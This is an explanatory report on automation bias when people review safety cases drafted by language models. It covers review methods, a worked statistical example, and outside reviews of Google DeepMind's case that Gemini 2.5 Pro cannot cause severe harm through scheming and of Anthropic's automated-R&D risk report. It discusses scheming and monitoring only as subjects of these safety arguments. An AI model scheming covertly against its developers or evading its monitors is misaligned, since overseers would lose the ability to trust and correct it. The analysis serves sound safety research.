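# Automation bias in the review of AI-drafted safety arguments

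## Safety arguments, their reviewers and automation bias

A safety case is a document that sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system to be acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, and the developers of the most capable AI systems are beginning to write them too. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The standard examples involve cars, aircraft and weapons, but the bias can also affect a person who has to decide whether a safety case drafted by a language model holds.

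### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition of a safety case, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies much the same idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

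Safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific rules of product design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Safety cases grew out of this dissatisfaction. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system achieves a safe outcome, and everyone else presumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them.

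Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for an imaginary AI model. The scope describes the model (a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account) and the conditions under which the case holds. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it stays below a set of "red lines", or levels of dangerous capability. The developer's evidence would be test results, a consultation with experts on where to set the red lines, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's capabilities. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a real safety case of this kind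 would be sound.

The safety argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim of safety. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, lists it alongside the evidence itself and a precise claim of what "safe" means. For example, if a model's low score on a biology test is offered as evidence of safety, somebody has to argue that the test resembles what an attacker would do and that the testers drew out the model's best performance. Such arguments are nearly always inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely but not certain, so somebody also has to decide how likely it must be.

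Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation, the Goal Structuring Notation, uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for steps of reasoning and circles for items of evidence. Others write prose, in which unclear English and cross-references can hide the argument's structure. Size makes the structure even harder to follow. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

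### Who reviews a safety case, and how

A reviewer is a person, inside or outside the developer, who judges whether a safety argument supports its conclusion. Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and acts on it. In the AI Security Institute's version, the reviewer is a red team, which either returns the case to its writer with feedback or approves it and passes it on. Few board members will read a 500-page case, so they depend heavily on the reviewer's judgment.

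Tim Kelly, then at the University of York, set out a procedure for reviewing safety arguments in "Reviewing Assurance Arguments – A Step-by-Step Approach" (2007). ("Assurance" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security or reliability.) The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) reproduces the procedure.

The reviewer first identifies the argument's key claims, assumptions, context and evidence. Experienced reviewers report that this is a main difficulty of the job. They use the term "industrial archaeology" for digging through documents to find an argument that the author never laid out. Reviewers can spend whole rounds of comments on presentation before they reach the substance.

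The reviewer next checks the argument's form, looking for circular reasoning, unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role and disconnected fragments. Software can do some of this checking. The reviewer then asks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow each inference, and may demand definitions or explanations before continuing.

Only after that does criticism begin. Are the premises, taken together, strong enough to carry the conclusion? The Safety-Critical Systems Club names six ways in which they may fall short. For an AI model the failures might look like this:

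- Coverage: the case concludes that the model is safe in general, and the developer tested only for biological and cyber risks.
- Dependency: two sets of results agree, but both came from the same faulty scoring program.
- Definition: the argument holds only for a use so narrow that it is no help to someone approving a public launch.
- Directness: the evidence concerns how carefully the staff worked, when the claim concerns what the model can do.
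- Relevance: the testers used an earlier version of the model.
- Robustness: the result falls just inside the limit, and on optimistic assumptions.

The reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are doubts or counter-arguments that weaken or overturn a claim if they stand. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when the case claims that a certain failure has never happened and the reviewer produces an incident report. With an undercutting defeater, the reviewer can accept the premise but show that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the Club's example, a driver doing 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, until someone adds that the road is private. An inductive argument always leaves room for another undercutting defeater, so the reviewer has to judge when to stop looking.

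Last, the reviewer checks that the cited evidence exists, that it supports what the author says it does, and that the people or tools that produced it deserve trust. The hardest part of this step, and of the whole review, is noticing when the document omits facts that would damage the argument. Only a reviewer who knows the field well will notice this.

Kelly orders the review steps from easy to hard, and the Club advises reviewers to halt when an early step fails. A clear, well-organised draft helps reviewers because they don't have to piece the argument together themselves, but they still have to criticise it. A reviewer who reaches that step without difficulty may take the ease as a sign that the argument is strong, when they have so far established only that it is readable.

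The standard for passing adds to the difficulty. The Club says that when outside authorities look at an unfinished case, the most a developer can usually hope for is a "non-negative" response, meaning that the case as it stands contains no serious flaw. Yu and colleagues, summarising Kelly, say that the certifying authority likewise gives final acceptance to a case that has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. In practice that can only mean that the reviewers found none, so reviewers who search less will pass more cases.

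### Automation bias and the errors it produces

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how people under automation bias watch both the system and the task less closely, and in severe cases side with the system against contrary evidence. The paper distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. Its case studies cover Tesla's driver assistance, Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and the American Patriot and AEGIS missile defence systems.

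The terms used to describe automation bias need some adapting for documents, which have no alarms. The closest equivalent in a safety case is its list of hazards and doubts, so a hazard missing from the draft is like an alarm that fails to sound.

| Term | Meaning | Example from document review |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | A reviewer uses the draft's list of hazards as the agenda and never writes one of her own |
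| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it | The draft lists nine hazards; the reviewer checks all nine and does not notice that theft of the model is absent |
| Commission error | Following wrong automated output despite available evidence against it | The draft calls a test "conservative"; the reviewer has read the appendix that shows otherwise and signs anyway |
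| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output when it is wrong | The reviewer agrees that forty test runs are enough, when forty are too few to reveal the failure in question |

Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. A reviewer can also accept a bad argument because her deadline is close or because she does not know enough statistics. Automation bias is hard to detect from outcomes alone, since a biased reviewer does no visible harm when the draft is good. Kahn and colleagues discuss harm from the opposite bias, against automation, in the case of AEGIS. A reviewer who rejects a sound argument because a machine wrote it makes a similar mistake.

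The British Post Office scandal, which involved no AI, is the closest of their examples to paperwork. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, and people believed its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. This was a commission error on an institutional scale. The case differs importantly from the review of a safety argument because the accounts were false and someone could in principle have shown this by checking them.

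### Why the question matters now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only this kind of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. An internal Safety Advisory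 Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

Reviewers inside at least one large developer must make safety decisions at every stage, with little settled practice to guide them. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. The open problems they list include how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Where no convention exists, whoever writes the draft has to choose one, and that choice stands unless a reviewer objects.

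Safety cases had critics before language models existed. Some engineers argue that a safety case gives false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl, Sett and colleagues report this criticism and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Language models can draft safety cases faster than people can review them. Writing and maintaining a large case by hand can take several months, but a language model can produce a fluent draft in minutes. Yu and colleagues cite several projects that use language models to generate safety cases, assess them and propose defeaters, while review remains mostly manual. They propose using language models for review as well. They tested four, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and found the reviews useful in part, but some contained invented material and others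 were too generic to help an author. They concluded that human reviewers are still needed. Those models are now old and newer ones may well do better, but a person would still have to read their output and decide whether to believe it.

### The question, and three comparisons inside it

Suppose a language model drafts the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues and gets every fact right. A fact-checker could confirm each test score and reference without ever asking why the limit concerns events with 1,000 deaths and not 100, or why one in ten million is the right probability. These are embedded judgments, meaning choices of framing, threshold or sufficiency that an argument relies on without defending. Such a judgment can be unwise without being false in the way that a misquoted score is false. A reviewer of a draft with no factual errors may therefore still accept a choice that she would never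 have made herself.

A polished machine draft may make reviewers accept judgments that they would otherwise challenge. A reviewer's acceptance of a threshold is not evidence of this by itself, since the threshold may be a good one. Testing for the effect requires comparing reviewers who had such a draft with similar reviewers who had something else, and the result depends on what the second group had. People who discuss the problem tend to conflate three different comparisons.

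One comparison is between reviews of machine-drafted and human-drafted safety arguments. The reviews could differ because the actual author affects what the draft contains, because the reviewer's belief about the author affects how much she trusts it, or both. To isolate trust, an experimenter would give two groups the same text and tell only one of them that a language model wrote it. If trust in machines is the problem, labels and training might help.

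The effect of polished prose is separate from the effect of AI authorship, since people also write smoothly and a language model can write clumsy notes on request. An experimenter can test the effect of polish by varying the prose while keeping the judgments and evidence fixed. If smooth prose lowers scrutiny, a consultant's polished report deserves as much suspicion as a chatbot's, and an "AI-generated" label would not address the cause.

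The order in which a reviewer works can also affect her judgment. If she reads a draft before she has thought about the system, it could narrow her thinking, even if it is a colleague's rough draft rather than a machine's. The remedy in that case is for her to write down the hazards and limits she would expect before she opens the draft.

When a company replaces human authors with a language model, it is likely to change three things at once. The author is a machine, the prose is smoother, and the draft arrives before anyone has done their own analysis. If reviewers then raise fewer objections, the company cannot tell which change was responsible, or whether the new drafts were better. An experimenter could separate the effects fully by crossing all three factors, which takes eight groups of reviewers, all judging a case with the same embedded judgments.

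## The judgments a safety argument contains: framing, thresholds and sufficiency

Framing is the choice of which system, uses, actors and harms a safety argument considers. A threshold is the value at which a measured result or risk counts as acceptable. A sufficiency judgment is the decision that the evidence is enough to support a claim. Each kind of judgment tends to appear in particular parts of the argument.

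The writer of a safety argument makes framing judgments when wording the main claim, stating the scope and defining harm. Breaking the main claim into sub-claims also involves framing, because the rest of the argument will omit any hazard that no sub-claim covers. The writer sets thresholds in the definition of harm (how many deaths make an event "severe") and in the pass mark for each test. Moving from evidence to a claim requires a judgment that the evidence is sufficient, which is often hidden behind a word such as "therefore" or "demonstrates".

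Every writer has to make these choices, because a safety argument has to be about some system and some harms, and testing has to stop at some point. The reviewer can dispute the reasons a writer gives for a choice, but if the writer gives none, the reviewer first has to notice that a choice was made.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's safety case contains this invented passage:

> The model is safe for public release because it cannot give meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. It solved 8 of 50 cyber tasks, below the 20% limit. Three experienced testers spent 40 hours each trying to make it assist an attack, and found nothing.

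Assume that every figure is correct. A reviewer could still question the passage at six points.

| Place in the argument | Wording or content | Kind of judgment | A question for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | "Safe for public release" | Framing | Why does a claim about safety in general rest on cyberattacks alone? |
| Scope | "The model" | Framing | Did the testers use the model by itself, or with the tools that customers will connect to it? |
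| Definition of harm | "Meaningful help", "serious" | Framing and threshold | How much damage makes an attack serious? |
| Breakdown into sub-claims | One on the model's skill, one on deliberate misuse | Framing | Which sub-claim covers damage that the model does by mistake? |
| Pass mark | 20% | Threshold | Why 20%, and not 5% or 40%? |
| Step from evidence to claim | 50 tasks, three testers | Sufficiency | Would a dangerous model have produced different results? |

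The passage contains no reason for the 20% limit. To defend it, the developer would have to connect the score with harm, for example by showing that models scoring under 20% gave attackers no measurable help in a trial. The developer would also have to explain why all 50 tasks count equally, since solving one very hard task may indicate more danger than solving seven easy ones.

The test does not show whether the model is under the 20% limit. The model solved 8 of the 50 tasks, or 16%, but the claim concerns cyberattacks in general, and these tasks are a sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7% to 29%, and the limit lies well inside it. (A success rate falls outside the interval if it would produce a score this low, or this high, less than 2.5% of the time.) A model with a true success rate of 25% would solve eight tasks or fewer about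 9% of the time.

For the whole interval to fall below 20%, the model would have to solve at most four of the 50 tasks, or keep its 16% score over roughly 400 tasks. These figures assume that the developer drew the tasks at random from those of the relevant kind and that the tasks are independent. If several tasks are variations on one problem, the 50 results contain less information than 50 independent results would.

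The testers' result is weaker still. If a share *p* of comparable testers could succeed within 40 hours, the chance that three in a row fail is (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 63%. By the usual statistical standard, three failures are therefore compatible with more than half of such testers succeeding.

More tasks and testers would fix the sufficiency judgment, but not the judgments about the framing or the threshold. A score of 16% on 10,000 tasks would show convincingly that the model is below 20%, but a reviewer could still ask why 20% is the right limit or why the case covers only cyberattacks. These judgments may be sound, but the reviewer can't tell from the passage. For example, a true rate of 29% might be harmless if the developer set the limit far below the level at which models become dangerous.

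### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

People also build such judgments into safety arguments. Outside reviewers found many in one document by Google DeepMind and one by Anthropic, and there is no indication that a language model drafted either.

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In one branch of the argument, DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. In the other, it used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

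Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe their review of this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Each began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, built its own model of the system and worked out its own risk pathways, the routes by which the AI model could cause severe harm. They weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project and could comment on a late draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

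Many of the findings concerned framing. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" (with goals other than those its developers intended). Most of the text defended the narrower claim that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming. Read literally, the top claim also covered severe harm from a misaligned model that hides nothing.

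DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also could not tell whether the case had supported a real decision or was research. Each reviewer independently listed its possible purposes, and together they collected 14.

DeepMind had published no model of the system, so the reviewers made their own. It has eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve actions, the software that gives the language model its instructions, and the language model's memory, tools and monitors. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. DeepMind's conclusion was about a deployed system, so the case needed an argument that the other ten components would not change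 the result.

The clearest threshold problem was that DeepMind never defined "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper had described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact level for society to decide. The reviewers could not assess the case without a level, so they set one. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, uses the death or severe injury of more than 50 people, or $1 billion of property damage. A scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority puts severe harm at 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of economic damage. The reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident.

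The reviewers' threshold for severe harm is also a judgment, though they gave its sources, and it affects their own argument. DeepMind's case relied on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited several past cases against this premise and called two of them especially clear. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold, so by their definition it was not severe harm and is not evidence against the premise.

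The reviewers also objected to DeepMind's sufficiency judgments. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the premise about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically been enough for all but the most skilled employees. DeepMind attributed the need for situational awareness to expert consensus and cited two works. One supported the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness but did not specify how much. The other also discussed ways a model could go wrong without any.

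The number of tests was similarly misleading. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but Barrett and colleagues judged that nine were variations on one pattern, which left about three distinct tests. DeepMind had called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and warned readers to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt".

Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether each result would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. In the invented cyber example, a model with a true success rate of 15% is about three times as likely to solve exactly 8 of 50 tasks as one with a rate of 25%. That is some evidence for the lower rate, but not much. The reviewers declined to publish such ratios for DeepMind's tests because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they wrote that the tests gave moderate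 support to the claim that the model lacked the particular skills measured, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

DeepMind had been fairly open about weaknesses. It had already noted about half of the roughly twenty defeaters the reviewers listed, and the reviewers praised the clear structure of its argument and its decision to publish the tests. But DeepMind also made a sufficiency judgment about the whole case when it wrote that the case would hold for the near future despite the doubts. It didn't estimate how much risk those doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

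Several features of the review make its results harder to interpret. No second team did the review using a different method, so it is unclear how much the method contributed. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-authored Assurance 2.0, the method whose success they report. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and judged a document that may have been research by the standards of a deployment decision. The reviewers regard the gaps as typical of the field rather than peculiar to DeepMind.

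The team's first individual readings, when pooled, already showed many of the concerns. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more. The structured stage that followed took about six weeks. At the end, the team went back to its early notes and found a few significant doubts that nobody had developed, including that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and that it treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing. The team spent four person-months on one round of comments on one safety case and still lost track of some objections.

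### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understood best, as an "early proxy" for other fields. It called this reasoning "sufficient to consider the risks from this threat model low for the time being". The claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model was already scoring near the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, which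 made them uninformative.

The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the section does not adequately support its conclusion. Two of the significant issues were about framing. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy, but Anthropic had given no argument for it, such as a comparison of how well models perform in different sciences. Anthropic had also considered only full automation. METR thought AI systems that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously and create the same dangers.

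The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which set the threshold at 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would tick the same box, so even unanimous answers could not establish that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in a percentage.

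METR doubted that the survey was strong enough evidence to rely on so heavily. Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's own experiments with software developers had made it sceptical that people accurately judge how much AI affects their work. The wording may also have biased the answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and headed the crucial table with a phrase about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

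It emerged in correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR's two versions differ mainly on this point. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended the original, which objects that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the sentence.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the section, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. A reviewer who just approved Anthropic's section would have reached the same conclusion as METR, so the outcome would not have shown that the argument was weak.

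The review ran from 6 March to 27 April and depended on non-public material from Anthropic, which gave METR the survey questions, a supplementary document and an internal review of the report. Without the questions, METR could not have examined the form's wording or its list of possible answers. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let both versions appear without redactions. Few safety documents get an outside review like this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request one for the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report when the newsletter thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

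### Confirmation bias in safety cases written by people

DeepMind and Anthropic were each arguing that their own model was safe. Engineers in older industries have long worried about authors in that position. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York, names Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. He lists confirmation bias, in which authors look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached, among the problems she identifies.

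An author with this bias can skew the argument without falsifying anything, by choosing a scope her evidence happens to cover, a limit the system happens to meet and a stopping point just after the results turn favourable. In Anthropic's survey, the heading about capabilities the company did not expect to see is a small example of how an expected answer can get into the evidence.

The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed what had gone wrong, including a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed no one. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case, which was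 prepared in 2004 and 2005, and the work produced, in his words, "a large amount of paper". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident report as blaming a "culture of paper safety" that had grown at the expense of real safety.

Practitioners have answered some of this criticism and accepted the rest. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson of the Noetic Group, a consultancy, called this a "bold statement" in his review of the paper. The charge of confirmation bias does not depend on the claim about accident rates. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as resting on false premises, for example that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They find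 the risk of confirmation bias credible, and their view carries some weight because they are researchers who help engineers write safety cases. They add that nobody has shown whether safety cases work, but that the same is true of most other safety activities.

It is uncertain how far authors can avoid confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* has a chapter on the subject, with advice on changing an organisation's culture as well as individual habits.

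In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, White (2014) accepted that anyone who writes a safety case intends from the start to argue that the system is safe, and asked whether this was confirmation bias. The question is fair, because a safety case is meant to argue for a conclusion. But its author has little reason to look for harms she left out or stricter limits she could have used, so the reviewer has to look for them.

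As a remedy, Leveson suggests trying to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues took this approach when they reviewed DeepMind's case. Reviewers who do this are likely to raise some objections that the developer could answer, so they need to hear its replies. Barrett and colleagues' review stopped after one round. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing system model and risk analysis instead of building their own.

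## What language models put into the safety arguments they draft

A developer who asks a language model for a safety case is asking it to argue that a system is safe. The prompt will rarely specify the scope, limits and evidence completely, so the model fills in the rest. Three studies give some idea of what models include in these drafts.

Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 32 short safety cases for two systems: an X-ray machine similar to airport body scanners, and a car component that judges from tyre noise whether the road is dry. Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, wrote a safety case for part of a self-driving system and then had the later GPT-4o recreate it. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used a Microsoft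 tool running GPT-4o in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. The tool drafted the opening chapter of a nuclear safety analysis, which describes the plant and outlines the safety case, for a hypothetical reactor in a real test facility.

### How unrequested judgments get into a draft

Templates are the best-documented source of framing in AI-drafted safety arguments. Odu and colleagues gave GPT-4o an argument pattern, which is a skeleton argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. A pattern sets in advance how the main claim divides into sub-claims, so much of the framing comes from whoever wrote the pattern. The Idaho tool followed an outline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, and some of the tool's drafts still contained blanks such as "[Facility Name]". An unfilled blank does little harm because a reviewer can see it, but a blank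 filled with something plausible is harder to notice.

GPT-4 also added material that nobody had requested. In one run, its X-ray case included a branch claiming compliance with all relevant safety standards and regulations, with "compliance certification documents" and "training records and operation manuals" listed as evidence. The prompt for that run explained the notation but gave no domain knowledge, so it provided no basis for assuming that these documents existed.

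Sivakumar and colleagues considered the branch a valid addition and suggested that GPT-4 can propose elements a human author might overlook. That may be true, but the branch also contains two judgments: that meeting the standards is part of what makes the machine safe, and that certificates and training records are enough to prove it.

Models also reproduce details typical of a kind of system, even when they are wrong for the system in question. The Idaho draft mentioned boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are used in other reactor technologies but were not safety features of this design. One reviewer objected to the draft's power figure of 600 megawatts because the facility can host at most 20, and guessed that the tool was generalising from larger reactors of the same family. The draft also gave the containment building a leakage limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second.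 The limit in the design document was 5,500, and no source document supported the higher figure.

Changing the Idaho tool's settings had a similar effect. The tool searches the project's documents for relevant passages, and a cutoff determines how closely a passage must match the request. When the team lowered the cutoff from 80% to 20%, the draft also included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres. Many nuclear sites have these, but the team could not clearly connect them to the project's documents. Limiting the tool to one passage per document also made the text more generic. The team judged these differences by eye, on a single section.

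These results show that generic content gets into drafts. It probably comes from patterns in the training data, but none of the studies traced a particular limit or feature to a published safety case.

The effect of requesting a particular conclusion is more speculative. Sivakumar and colleagues' prompt for the tyre-noise component asked for a "structured and convincing argument that the classifier fulfilled its technical requirements". A model that follows this instruction will produce an argument that the component is safe. It might also set an easier limit or rely on weaker evidence than it would in a neutral assessment. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same facts twice, asking once for a safety case and once for a neutral assessment, and comparing the limits and evidence. None of the three studies did this.

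### What the drafting studies scored

| Study | Drafts compared | Measure | Average scores, in the order of the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 16 for the tyre-noise component, 16 for the X-ray machine | Likeness to a human-written case, from 1 (best) to 5 | 3.0 and 3.38 |
| | | Reasonableness of the elements, from 1 (best) to 5 | 2.69 and 2.31 |
| | | Similarity of meaning according to software, at most 1 | 0.89 and 0.87 |
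| Odu and colleagues | Five with full background material, five with a bare request | Exact match with the human-written case | 0.386 and 0.014 |
| | | Overlap in wording (the BLEU score) | 0.47 and 0.01 |
| | | Similarity of meaning according to software | 0.82 and 0.212 |
| Sinha Roy and colleagues | One section each from the GPT-4o tool, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts, technical detail, completeness and citation, from 1 to 5 (best) | 2.5, 3.3 and 5 |

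None of these measures shows whether the scope, the limits or the amount of evidence was well chosen. The first two studies mostly measured resemblance to a human-written case. Even "reasonableness" meant that an element could plausibly have appeared in the human case, and a generic addition can meet that criterion as easily as a thoughtful one.

The software measure was especially insensitive. For the tyre-noise component, Sivakumar and colleagues varied whether the prompt contained domain knowledge and whether it explained the notation. When the prompt had both rather than neither, the three human raters' average score for likeness improved from 3.5 to 2.5 (lower is better), but the software's score fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.895. A measure that misses an improvement this obvious to people is unlikely to detect a changed limit.

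Resemblance to a human-written safety case is a good standard for an AI-drafted one only if the human-written case is itself good. The human-written X-ray case claims that "all causes of overradiation have been eliminated", which doesn't cover electric shock or fire, so a draft that closely matched it would omit them too.

Odu and colleagues' own case contains other choices a reviewer might dispute. They listed possible malfunctions by putting "wrongly" in front of each of five functions, such as predicting where an obstacle will be. The list therefore includes wrong predictions but not late or missing ones. They also assumed that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian, that obstacles act independently, and that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour in operation.

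They also required the system to predict the future positions of obstacles with an average error of at most 0.001 metres. They included no reason for the figure, and a millimetre is an extraordinarily strict limit for predicting a pedestrian's position. Two of the co-authors then reviewed the case against nine criteria, most of them about clarity and form, and gave it an average rating of 1.28, where 1 is best. A more defensible limit would not have improved GPT-4o's results on any of the study's measures.

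The better of the two Baidu results came from the full prompt, which contained material the authors had produced while writing the human case. The score therefore partly measures how well GPT-4o put that material back in place. The full prompt also differed from the bare one in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which part helped.

The Idaho team had no human-written chapter in the new format to compare with, so experts judged the drafts directly. Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole GPT-4o chapter, and one wrote that it did not define "safety classification or system boundaries". This criticism of framing came from a free-form comment rather than from any of the scores.

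The team compared three models' drafts of one section. GPT-5.2's draft received full marks for factual correctness but did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The team still gave the draft 3 out of 5 for completeness, which the scoring guide defines as adequate. The section was about major structures, so an author might defend leaving the system out.

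### The NASA survey

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the earlier research in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) to find out whether there was "any science behind the buzz". Regulators had begun to show interest, and a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration said that certification documents could be "auto generated".

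They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Some proposed more than one use for language models. Seven proposed using them to write arguments or parts of arguments, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal language. Twelve aimed to do the job better by using the models, and six aimed to save money. Only eight described a study of whether the method worked, and these studies were of three kinds.

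Four works used **knowledge checks**, which quizzed a model about notation. In one, Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer 13 questions about rules and six about generating elements, and gave it an A. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals on the internet. They also say such tests rest on a reification fallacy, the mistake of treating a representation as the thing itself.

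Six works used **replication checks**, which tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors rated each result as a complete, partial or failed match. The researchers reported that the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters".

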